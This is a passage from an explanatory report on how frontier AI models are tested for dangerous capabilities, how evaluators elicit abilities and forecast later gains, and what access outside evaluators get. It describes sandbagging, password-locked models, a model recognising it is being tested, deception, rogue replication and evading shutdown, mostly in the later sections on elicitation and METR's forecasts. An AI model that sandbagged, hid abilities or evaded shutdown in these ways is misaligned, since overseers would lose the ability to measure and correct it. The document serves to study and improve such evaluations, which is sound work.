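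Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It needed this second schedule because it proposed to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, and a better scaffold can make a model much more capable without improving those predictions.

The autonomy tests also allowed for later improvements. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert 2 to 8 hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. A model that passed half the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic budgeted about $1,000 per attempt and said it would raise that amount to reflect known improvements it had not yet implemented.

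By 2024, Anthropic's staff were calling the score that triggers the alarm a "yellow line" and the dangerous capability a "red line". If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause until it had stronger safeguards or new tests showed that the model was still below the red line.

Anthropic also promised to forecast each new model's abilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next level. These forecasts were for executives and the board, and did not commit the company to anything.

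### The forecast for Claude 3 Opus

The first full use of the policy came with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the testers used a version that refused less often, and it crossed none of the policy's thresholds. It failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks, though it passed a simplified version of one. In biology, the threshold was non-experts answering advanced weapons questions over 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone, and the testers found only a minor gain. In hacking, the model scored 30% on one of the tasks on finding software flaws, but only after substantial hints.

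Some results also suggested that the testers had missed some of the model's ability. Opus did worse than its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on some tests of biological design, which is hard to explain otherwise. When given detailed hints about an attack, it often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections. Anthropic acknowledged that more work could improve elicitation for both autonomy and weapons, and said that its thresholds included a margin to allow for this.

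Anthropic quantified that allowance in a longer evaluation report, published in May 2024 alongside its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. The report was adapted from one that Anthropic's board received before the model's release. The evaluation teams wrote that they had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model. Their method of removing refusals might have damaged its abilities, and their prompts and scaffolds were probably far from optimal, especially for the weapons tests.

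The teams then estimated how likely the model was to cross the yellow lines after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining (the large initial training run). They put the chance at roughly 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lines, and 5% for hacking. The chance of crossing at least one line was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how much the three outcomes overlapped, which is high for a model that Anthropic had just placed at level 2.

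The teams called the estimate informal and rough, and gave no method for it. They also warned that the lines would probably change at the next policy update, which made the forecast hard to score. One employee who contributed to it later said his numbers allowed for uncertainty about which lines Anthropic would draw for the next round. He thought others might have had the existing lines in mind. The 30% may therefore be an average of answers to two different questions. He also said he had learned to avoid very low probabilities from his training in calibration, the practice of matching stated probabilities to how often things happen.

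Anthropic replaced the five autonomy tasks in a later round of tests. Scoring the forecast would have required keeping the old tasks, spending three months on elicitation, and testing the same Claude 3 Opus again. Even then, three probabilities from a single round could show very little about the forecasters' skill. For example, a 30% forecast would still have been reasonable if the model had not crossed any threshold.

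### Should a forecast be able to stop training?

In the online discussion of Anthropic's post, a critic asked what probability of crossing a threshold would count as having crossed it already. His concern was the general rule rather than Claude 3, because Anthropic had promised to test with nearly its best elicitation to avoid underestimating what a thief could do with the model. He thought that if the company expected better elicitation within three months, it could reasonably count some of that gain now, giving less weight to gains further off.

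The employee replied that Anthropic could continue training almost regardless of the probability. He said the yellow lines were a buffer before the red lines, which were themselves a sixfold buffer before real danger. If the company found a technique likely to push the model over a yellow line, he expected it to rerun the tests early. He thought a pause would disrupt other projects for little benefit. He saw the forecasts as a way to set priorities, since a high probability meant that Anthropic should write harder tests or put more work into elicitation. He feared that letting a high probability also stop training would distort the estimates.

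The buffer is the weakest part of this answer. The 2023 policy describes one sixfold gap, between the warning tests and the level of concern, so it isn't clear that a second one existed. There wasn't good evidence for the first one either. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024, on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make confident predictions about buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal because abilities were still rising fairly smoothly with scale.

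The autonomy line also had a statistical problem. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review of the October 2024 policy, one reader noted that the yellow line used five tasks of the same kind that defined the red line. A model able to pass exactly half of such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five about half the time, and would then look safe. The one-in-ten rule made the test stricter, which may have compensated for this, but nobody had shown by how much.

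The worry about distortion is more convincing. If staff know that an estimate of 30% will halt their company's training, they have a reason to write 25%. A threshold score fixed in advance is harder to manipulate, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in its *Reflections* for choosing thresholds before testing. Outside forecasters would feel less of this pressure, so the worry applies more to binding forecasts by Anthropic's own staff than to binding forecasts in general.

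For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the employee's answer is mostly sound. The developer can test the model again when a new technique appears, add safeguards, or withdraw it. The 2023 policy covers the case in which a model already in service turns out to be able to pass the tests after all: Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If the tests come often enough, a wrong forecast costs a few months of exposure. (Critics could still ask for a wider margin when the forecast is bad, which is a milder remedy than a pause.)

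Retesting gives no such protection once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them. Safety then depends on the margin the model had at that point, and the forecast has to cover years. If the chance of crossing a given yellow line were 30% each quarter, the chance of crossing it within a year would be 76%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the easy gains come first, but a three-month forecast is still too short.

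The policy also made theft more likely for the models whose safety depended on the forecast. At level 2, Anthropic promised to protect the weights only against opportunistic attackers. Stronger security began at level 3, so a model wrongly rated level 2 would have been under-protected against theft as well as having too little margin.

### The informal forecasts of October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the first version on 15 October, committed the company to a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The earlier interval was three months, which Anthropic found had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The most recent round had finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* described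 six months as acceptable for the time being but too long once models came closer to being dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a light revision that took effect in March, allowed the company to leave a model under existing safeguards only if it found that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The company counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic therefore had to make some forecast of later gains as part of the safety judgement, because whether an advance is surprising depends on what was expected.

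Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full assessment. This included estimating how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round began. Keeping the tasks the same fixes one defect of the Claude 3 forecast, because the estimate can then turn out right or wrong. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until people could rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough.

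The rules on theft were less demanding. Anthropic would leave some safety margin in case someone stole a model, or modified it through the company's own fine-tuning service, in the months after a test. It didn't say how much, and called such effects very difficult to estimate. The margin didn't cover a thief who kept working on the model for more than a few months.

### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

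Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained one explicit growth rate, an estimate that the effective compute of frontier models had risen about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic multiplied three factors: 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. It called the post-training factor an "informal estimate". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that this factor is too high, but Lifland and colleagues' central estimate of it was 10.

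Anthropic used the 35 to define a dangerous speed of AI research, not to set the size of a buffer. A model would cross that threshold if it brought about two years of normal progress in one, which is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. But the same rate also gives the life of the sixfold buffer. If effective compute grows by a factor r each year, the buffer lasts

12 × ln 6 / ln r months.

| Yearly growth | What it includes | How long a sixfold buffer lasts |
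|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Post-training only, by Anthropic's estimate | About 20 months |
| 10 times | Post-training only, by Lifland and colleagues' central estimate | About 9 months |
| 35 times | Larger runs, better algorithms and post-training, by Anthropic's estimates | About 6 months |
| 118 times | The same, with 10 instead of 3 for post-training | About 4½ months |

The first two rows apply to a stolen finished model. Only post-training moves it towards the dangerous level, because the thief isn't repeating the original training run. Twenty months is comfortable for a developer that retests every three or six months, but a stolen model can remain in use for much longer. The last two rows apply to the developer's own line of models. At 35-fold growth a year, six months of progress uses up almost the whole buffer, though the fourfold rule would require a new test after less than five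 months.

These figures assume steady growth, but a single technique can bring a sudden jump. If a dangerous capability made a ninefold gain like the one Epoch AI estimated for o1, a model just below the warning level would pass the dangerous level in one step. The 1% rule might not have covered o1's gain either, since the reasoning training may have used well over 1% of the original compute. Anthropic wrote in its *Reflections* that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it.

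### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the role of outsiders

OpenAI and Google DeepMind handled later gains in similar ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's. OpenAI also planned to test versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse and to forecast how risks would develop. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but did not give its size. A buffer the size of Anthropic's would have left no extra margin with tests that far apart.

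Both companies revised their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI required tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, which narrows the elicitation gap at test time but doesn't account for better scaffolds developed later. Google DeepMind set its alert threshold to give warning when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. That requires a forecast, but the company published no rate of improvement that outsiders could use to check it.

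Anthropic did its forecasting internally. Its 2025 policy mentions "expert forecasters", but their role had been to help it decide which capabilities to prioritise. The company would consider outside test results "when available", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. In 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether modest improvements in scaffolding or tools could let Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and outsiders later reviewed some of its reasoning. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that one respondent had never directly put the chance below 50%, and expected Anthropic to correct its report to make that clear.

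## How tests before release are run, and what access evaluators get (2024 to 2025)

Every forecast of later gains starts from a test score, which can be far too low if the test is done carelessly. In March 2024, alongside its example protocol, METR (2024) published guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". But the guidelines set out every step, including what to do with failed attempts, and government testers used a similar procedure later that year.

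### One evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators start from a threat model, because it determines which abilities matter and which version of the model to test. If they are worried that someone will steal the weights and fine-tune them, they need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They also test the refusals and filters if the concern is misuse by ordinary customers. No single set of tests covers every risk, and METR (2024) recommended separate evaluations for the risks that its protocol on autonomous systems would miss.

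According to METR's *Resources*, an overview of the materials released with the protocol, METR wrote most of its tasks from scratch so that models would not have memorised the solutions. METR acknowledged that it had few long tasks, and that the set measured general skill at engineering and research more than the ability to carry out the steps of any particular threat model.

Tasks can also be broken. If a file is missing or the scoring is wrong, the model gets zero, which looks like evidence of safety. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, its rules for people who write tests, therefore requires proof that a person or a model can complete at least one sample. Test writers must also run their test on a frontier model and read the logs for faults that might have lowered its score.

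Evaluators use human baselines to interpret a model's score. METR based its estimates of task length on people's actual attempts where it had them. Other evaluators give experts the same questions, or record how long the fastest human team took. These comparisons can understate the model's ability. METR warned that in some tasks people relied on information the agent never received, and that some websites block visitors who behave like bots.

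The evaluators then split the tasks into a practice set and a held-out set, and use the practice set to improve the agent. METR expected the agent to have basic fine-tuning, which had mattered a lot in its GPT-4 experiment, and a scaffold that lets the model reason step by step, run commands and keep track of long tasks. After each round, the evaluators read the failures and sort them into three kinds.

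| Kind of failure | Example | On practice tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, correct it by hand and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Let the failure stand |
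| Tradeoff: an easy fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the most important ones | Let the failure stand, or treat it as spurious |

METR counted a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the field could spot and correct it and the model kept erring in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, it probably needs only a little more training, but misjudging difficulty in both directions is a real limitation. The evaluators can stop practising once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major kinds of failure. They can also stop after dealing with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing.

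Suppose the agent then succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts on held-out tasks. The evaluators read the other 60 and find that 10 failed because the agent refused and 5 because a browsing tool crashed. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55%, while rerunning them after a fix gives a score between 40% and 55%. METR allowed either method but would not have accepted the original 40%, since a later user could easily make the same repairs. If the threshold were 50%, the choice of method could determine whether the agent reaches it.

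Somebody has to read every held-out attempt that fell short of the best score and write down why it failed. METR listed patterns that should make the reader suspicious:

- An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task may have met ambiguous instructions or a tool that sometimes crashes.
- Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.
- Occasional success on very hard tasks suggests that lucky guesses can work.
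- A much higher score on practice tasks than on held-out ones may mean that the evaluators fitted the agent to the practice tasks.
- If the total falls after the evaluators exclude or rerun faulty attempts, they may be gaming the test.

METR also recommended trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are known, or on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators can't recover the hidden ability, they have less reason to trust a low score on a new model.

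The evaluators' report should describe the failures and explain any suspicious patterns. METR wanted the evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they had used was large enough. Another team could check the first declaration by trying to do better, and anyone could later compare the forecast with the model's actual performance. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should publish, including what a test measured, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions.

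METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish this kind of elicitation within a month. Much of that time goes into reading transcripts to sort real failures from spurious ones. Evaluators can overestimate the model by excusing a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it by missing an easy fix.

### How the tests differ between biology and hacking

Biology tests often measure knowledge, since evaluators can't let a model work on dangerous pathogens. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many about why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 during a week of access in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test, though most experts had answered only some of the questions. SecureBio could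 run the test in a week because it already had the questions and the experts' scores.

Refusals can spoil such a test. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, but it often refused SecureBio's protein-design tasks, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of another SecureBio test. Even a high score on the remaining questions would be weak evidence of how well it could answer the ones it refused.

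A model that answers questions better than an expert may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), where one group of novices could use AI models and the internet, and another could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at one basic step, growing cells. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this step, compared with 63% of the internet-only group.

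But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology tasks done on a computer.

So a test on a computer can greatly overstate how much a model helps users in the laboratory. But the laboratory trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. So few people finished the sequence that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62). The trial tested models from mid-2025, and evaluators could hardly repeat it with 153 people in the week before each release.

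Hacking tests are easier to score. In a typical challenge, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, and a program checks whether it has submitted the right one. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, ran such tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It was their second joint test, after the one that October described in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

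The British institute used 47 challenges, which experts had graded by difficulty. Of these, 32 were the institute's own private challenges, so a model could not have learned their answers from the web. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 79% of the challenges at the "technical non-expert" level, and the best older model solved 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", the technical report gives 46% for both, but the web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% for o1.

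The American institute used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, which had taken the fastest human teams from under ten minutes to many hours. It gave every model ten attempts at each. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best older model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, the standard error on o1's result is about 8 percentage points. But o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three more in cryptography, so it was probably a little better. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

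The two institutes also tested o1 on biology and AI development. In an American test of whether an agent could improve a machine-learning program, o1 scored 48% and the best older model 49%. In the British software tests, o1 scored 50% and the best older model 67%. The American institute found that o1 performed about as well as the older models on biology questions, and better when the model could use bioinformatics software. The British institute did not publish its biology results. Overall, the institutes found o1 largely comparable to the older models except in cryptography.

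The institutes followed a procedure much like METR's. They ran a practice set, corrected prompts and test environments, and then ran all the tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice set and then ran all the tests again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed their agents to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better trained to use tools might do better on many tests, and that users would probably find techniques the institutes had missed. They also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost.

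That makes "on a par" weak evidence about what o1 could do with more effort. Its low software score may reflect the trouble with tools, since Epoch AI later found that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on hard science questions. METR had a similar experience with the first o1 models that year. Small changes to the scaffold improved METR's agents a lot. After about ten days, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR would not put an upper limit on the models' abilities.

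### When a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, with a partial exception for human misuse. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned, explains in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* what that exception requires. The testers stand in for the person who might later misuse the model, so their result is an upper limit only if they are at least as capable as that person.

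For human misuse, the comparison depends mostly on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than any group of lone terrorists. It can't match everyone who works on open models around the world, but it can read what they publish, and a lone terrorist could use only their published work too.

This holds only for methods that exist on the day of the test. Redwood Research, too, counts on repeated testing to catch later methods while a model stays on secure servers. For a model with public weights, Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team able to stand in for the whole research community over the following years.

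Testers with a week or a month also need some advantage to make up for the attacker's extra time, most obviously a version of the model that never refuses. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published after OpenAI's limited release of that model in June 2026, the launch version refused a task about getting past a biosecurity check. A version without refusals scored higher on the task than any model SecureBio had tested before. Testers with only the launch version would have learned nothing about this ability, which would still have been available to anyone who later found a way around the refusals.

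Fine-tuning is another advantage testers need when the expected attacker can fine-tune too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such attackers can be customers as well as people who steal a model, because some developers let customers fine-tune their models and researchers had repeatedly got around the checks on such services.

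Extra computation can also help, but large token budgets are so cheap that it is hard to outspend an attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it tested capabilities at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That removes one cause of underestimation, but it gives the testers no advantage over a customer who can choose the same setting and has a better scaffold.

Bowen and colleagues also explained why an evaluator should test a model both with and without its safeguards. The test without them estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. The test with them estimates how much harm the public service allows, though only as a lower bound, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing. A model that has a dangerous ability but refuses reliably may be acceptable as a service and unacceptable as a download. In their review of published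 tests, the outside evaluators had mostly worked with the safeguarded version. (The two institutes had at least tested an o1 without all of its planned safeguards.)

Even a skilled and well-equipped team may get a low score if a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One remedy is to test a version that its developer has trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research expects this training to remove a general reluctance, which would also show up during the training. It may not remove underperformance limited to the few tests that matter most.

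Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, rewarding it for doing well. Redwood Research says this works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, so that there is something to correct, and the people or programs grading it can tell poor work from good. The first condition can fail if evaluators train on five of ten dangerous tasks, because the model may do its best on those five and hold back on one of the others. The second can fail if the model is better than its graders at some task, because they may then reward work well below its best.

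Sandbagging may leave traces. A model might score below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy problems while solving harder ones. Such oddities would be more visible if the model held back on only a few tasks. To hold back on many, it would have to resist its developer's whole effort to make it more capable. A Redwood Research author thought the models then available could not sandbag in a targeted way, but wrote that nobody had investigated this rigorously.

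### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators can meet these conditions only if the developer lets them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described three levels of access and what evaluators can find at each. Their account also indicates what a clean result at each level can rule out.

| Level | What the evaluators get | Time | What a clean result can help to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
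| AL1 | They can question the model, read its reasoning, switch off filters and use versions without refusals. They get basic facts about training data, tools and the developer's own tests, and fuller details of the safeguards. | At least 20 business days | Dangerous abilities that basic prompting would reveal |
| AL2 | They can also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it chooses words and see the probability of each word. They learn how the developer ran its tests. | At least 20 business days | Abilities that appear after fine-tuning, and rare behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss |
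| AL3 | They can also inspect the model's internal calculations and set their own training goals. They get full internal test reports and details of the training data. | More than 20 business days | Many hidden abilities, including some that the model conceals on purpose |

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who can only ask questions may need thousands of tries to notice. With the probabilities available at AL2, an evaluator can estimate the rate from far fewer. At AL3, evaluators can look for internal signs that a model has knowledge missing from its output. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full internal access on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from open models. They thought it was clearly feasible for developers to provide AL2.

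In practice, access could fall short even of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build special scaffolds or rerun tests that failed. They can run existing tests, as SecureBio did with its virology questions, but a week is too short for elicitation like METR's, which took a month.

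Apollo found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The short testing period mattered because more time, along with deeper access, might have helped Apollo find out whether this was the reason.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. An evaluator who is short of time can use fewer samples if they can see the model's output probabilities. But extensive training details are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them, and documentation won't reveal hidden behaviour that can be found only by inspecting the model's internals.

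In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. SecureBio helped to develop it, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions contributions from METR's staff. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, list its main conditions:

- enough access to the model, which means at least being able to ask it anything and ideally includes its internals;
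- enough computation to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which applies these rules, says that developers sometimes cover the cost of a test but that payment never depends on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 by keeping some tasks to itself and giving developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model on the questions it failed.

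AEF-1's weakness is the word "enough", because whether access is adequate depends on what the evaluator goes on to claim. A week might be enough for a multiple-choice test but far too short to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. SecureBio sensibly says in its public reports when access was insufficient, which warns readers but doesn't give evaluators more time.

Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access and leaves open who gets it and who can take it away. An evaluator that relies on free credits from a developer has a reason to avoid findings that might lead the developer to withdraw them. Adan and colleagues also found that an organisation can take part in a test but have little control over it. In a joint government exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data, but the published record does not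 show it running any of the models. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to advise on how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

### Developers' objections

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside tests with reservations. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends them "where appropriate" and calls for them to be secure and suited to their purpose. Charnock and colleagues addressed two objections to wider access: security and the demands on staff.

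The security objection has some merit. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to its internal calculations might help someone reconstruct the weights. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a filter could leak the method, and a dishonest one could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

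Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do much of this work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can issue accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what the job requires, log what everyone does and require confidentiality agreements. Other industries use the same methods with auditors.

These measures address concerns about stolen weights better than concerns about what evaluators remember. Some of the more ambitious technical solutions, which would let evaluators examine a model without seeing its secrets, are still too slow or awkward for routine use at scale. Strict security can also compromise the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes giving outsiders access close to that of staff, lists controls such as company-managed devices and personnel vetting, but warns that a developer with too much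 control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence.

Outside tests also take up the company's staff time. Somebody has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and the people who know how to do this are often busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators, and using standards such as AEF-1 so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate the terms for each test. That would reduce the work per test, but a four-week test would still need more supervision than a one-week test and might still delay a release.

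A longer test also raises the chance that the developer will change the model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting with an early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on the one that the developer said was representative of the launch model. SecureBio had to accept that assurance at the time.

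## METR's forecasts for the months after GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025)

Some of the harms that outside evaluators worry about could happen before a developer releases a model, so even a perfect test in the last weeks before release would come too late to prevent them. METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist, employees could misuse a model in secret, and a misaligned agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines. It argued that testing just before sale suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR therefore asked developers to test earlier and to forecast what future models could do.

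The same problem came up when METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. In its summary in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model. So METR also tried to make a claim about models that OpenAI had not yet finished.

### The time horizon

METR's forecasts measure ability by time horizon. The 2024 protocol calculated a horizon by adding up success rates over seven levels of task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a curve, using 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in AI research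 engineering. For most tasks, METR calculated length as the geometric mean of people's successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. A larger a means a more capable model, and a larger b means that its odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon p is one half, which makes the left side zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

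GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which means METR estimated that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That rate is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR counts as two hours long may therefore take an insider less than half an hour.

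Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it seemed to have doubled about every four months, but that rate came from only seven models, and they had little confidence in it. Both rates also appear in the forecasts.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025. If the easy stretch inflated METR's growth rates, forecasts for longer tasks would tend to be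 too high, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

### GPT-5 and "incremental development"

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5, and OpenAI summarised its findings in the August 2025 system card. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It also thought the model was unlikely to be capable of deceiving researchers about its abilities in any important way, sabotaging further AI development, or "rogue replication", which means obtaining and keeping the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown. METR tentatively judged that these conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after "some further incremental development", such as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

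METR's evidence about GPT-5 itself included a time horizon that fitted the long-term trend. There were also at least seven tasks on which GPT-5 never succeeded, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits. An automated monitor checked the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But human readers saw GPT-5 sometimes reason about being tested, and in one case it correctly named both METR and the task. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have defeated these checks, and it relied partly on its judgement that GPT-5 was nowhere near that capable.

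METR's claim about further development was weaker than it looked, because it covered only models whose gain over GPT-5 was no larger than GPT-5's gain over o3. The time horizon had risen from an hour and a half for o3 to about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, a factor of 1.5. Another gain of that size would bring it to roughly three and a half hours. That would take about four months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about ten weeks if it doubled every four months. The claim did not depend on either rate, because it applied to any model within that gain, however soon or late OpenAI went beyond it.

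METR acknowledged the problem in November, when it wrote that forward-looking claims should be defined by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power, to avoid circularity. Its August claim amounted to saying that models slightly more capable than GPT-5 would be only slightly more dangerous. OpenAI could learn from this that METR thought the danger was more than one small step in capability away. But a safety margin also has to last until the next test, and a company can't plan that test from a claim that leaves out the speed of development.

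### The November forecast, step by step

METR's next forecast concerned GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025 and had trained to summarise its own work so that it could continue past its context limit, a process called compaction. METR asked whether, within six months, OpenAI's models could replicate on their own, speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise set off an explosive rise in AI capabilities. It did not assess weapons, misuse or whether the model was misaligned. It also dropped sabotage of a developer's research, which it had covered for GPT-5, because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer.

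The calculation went as follows.

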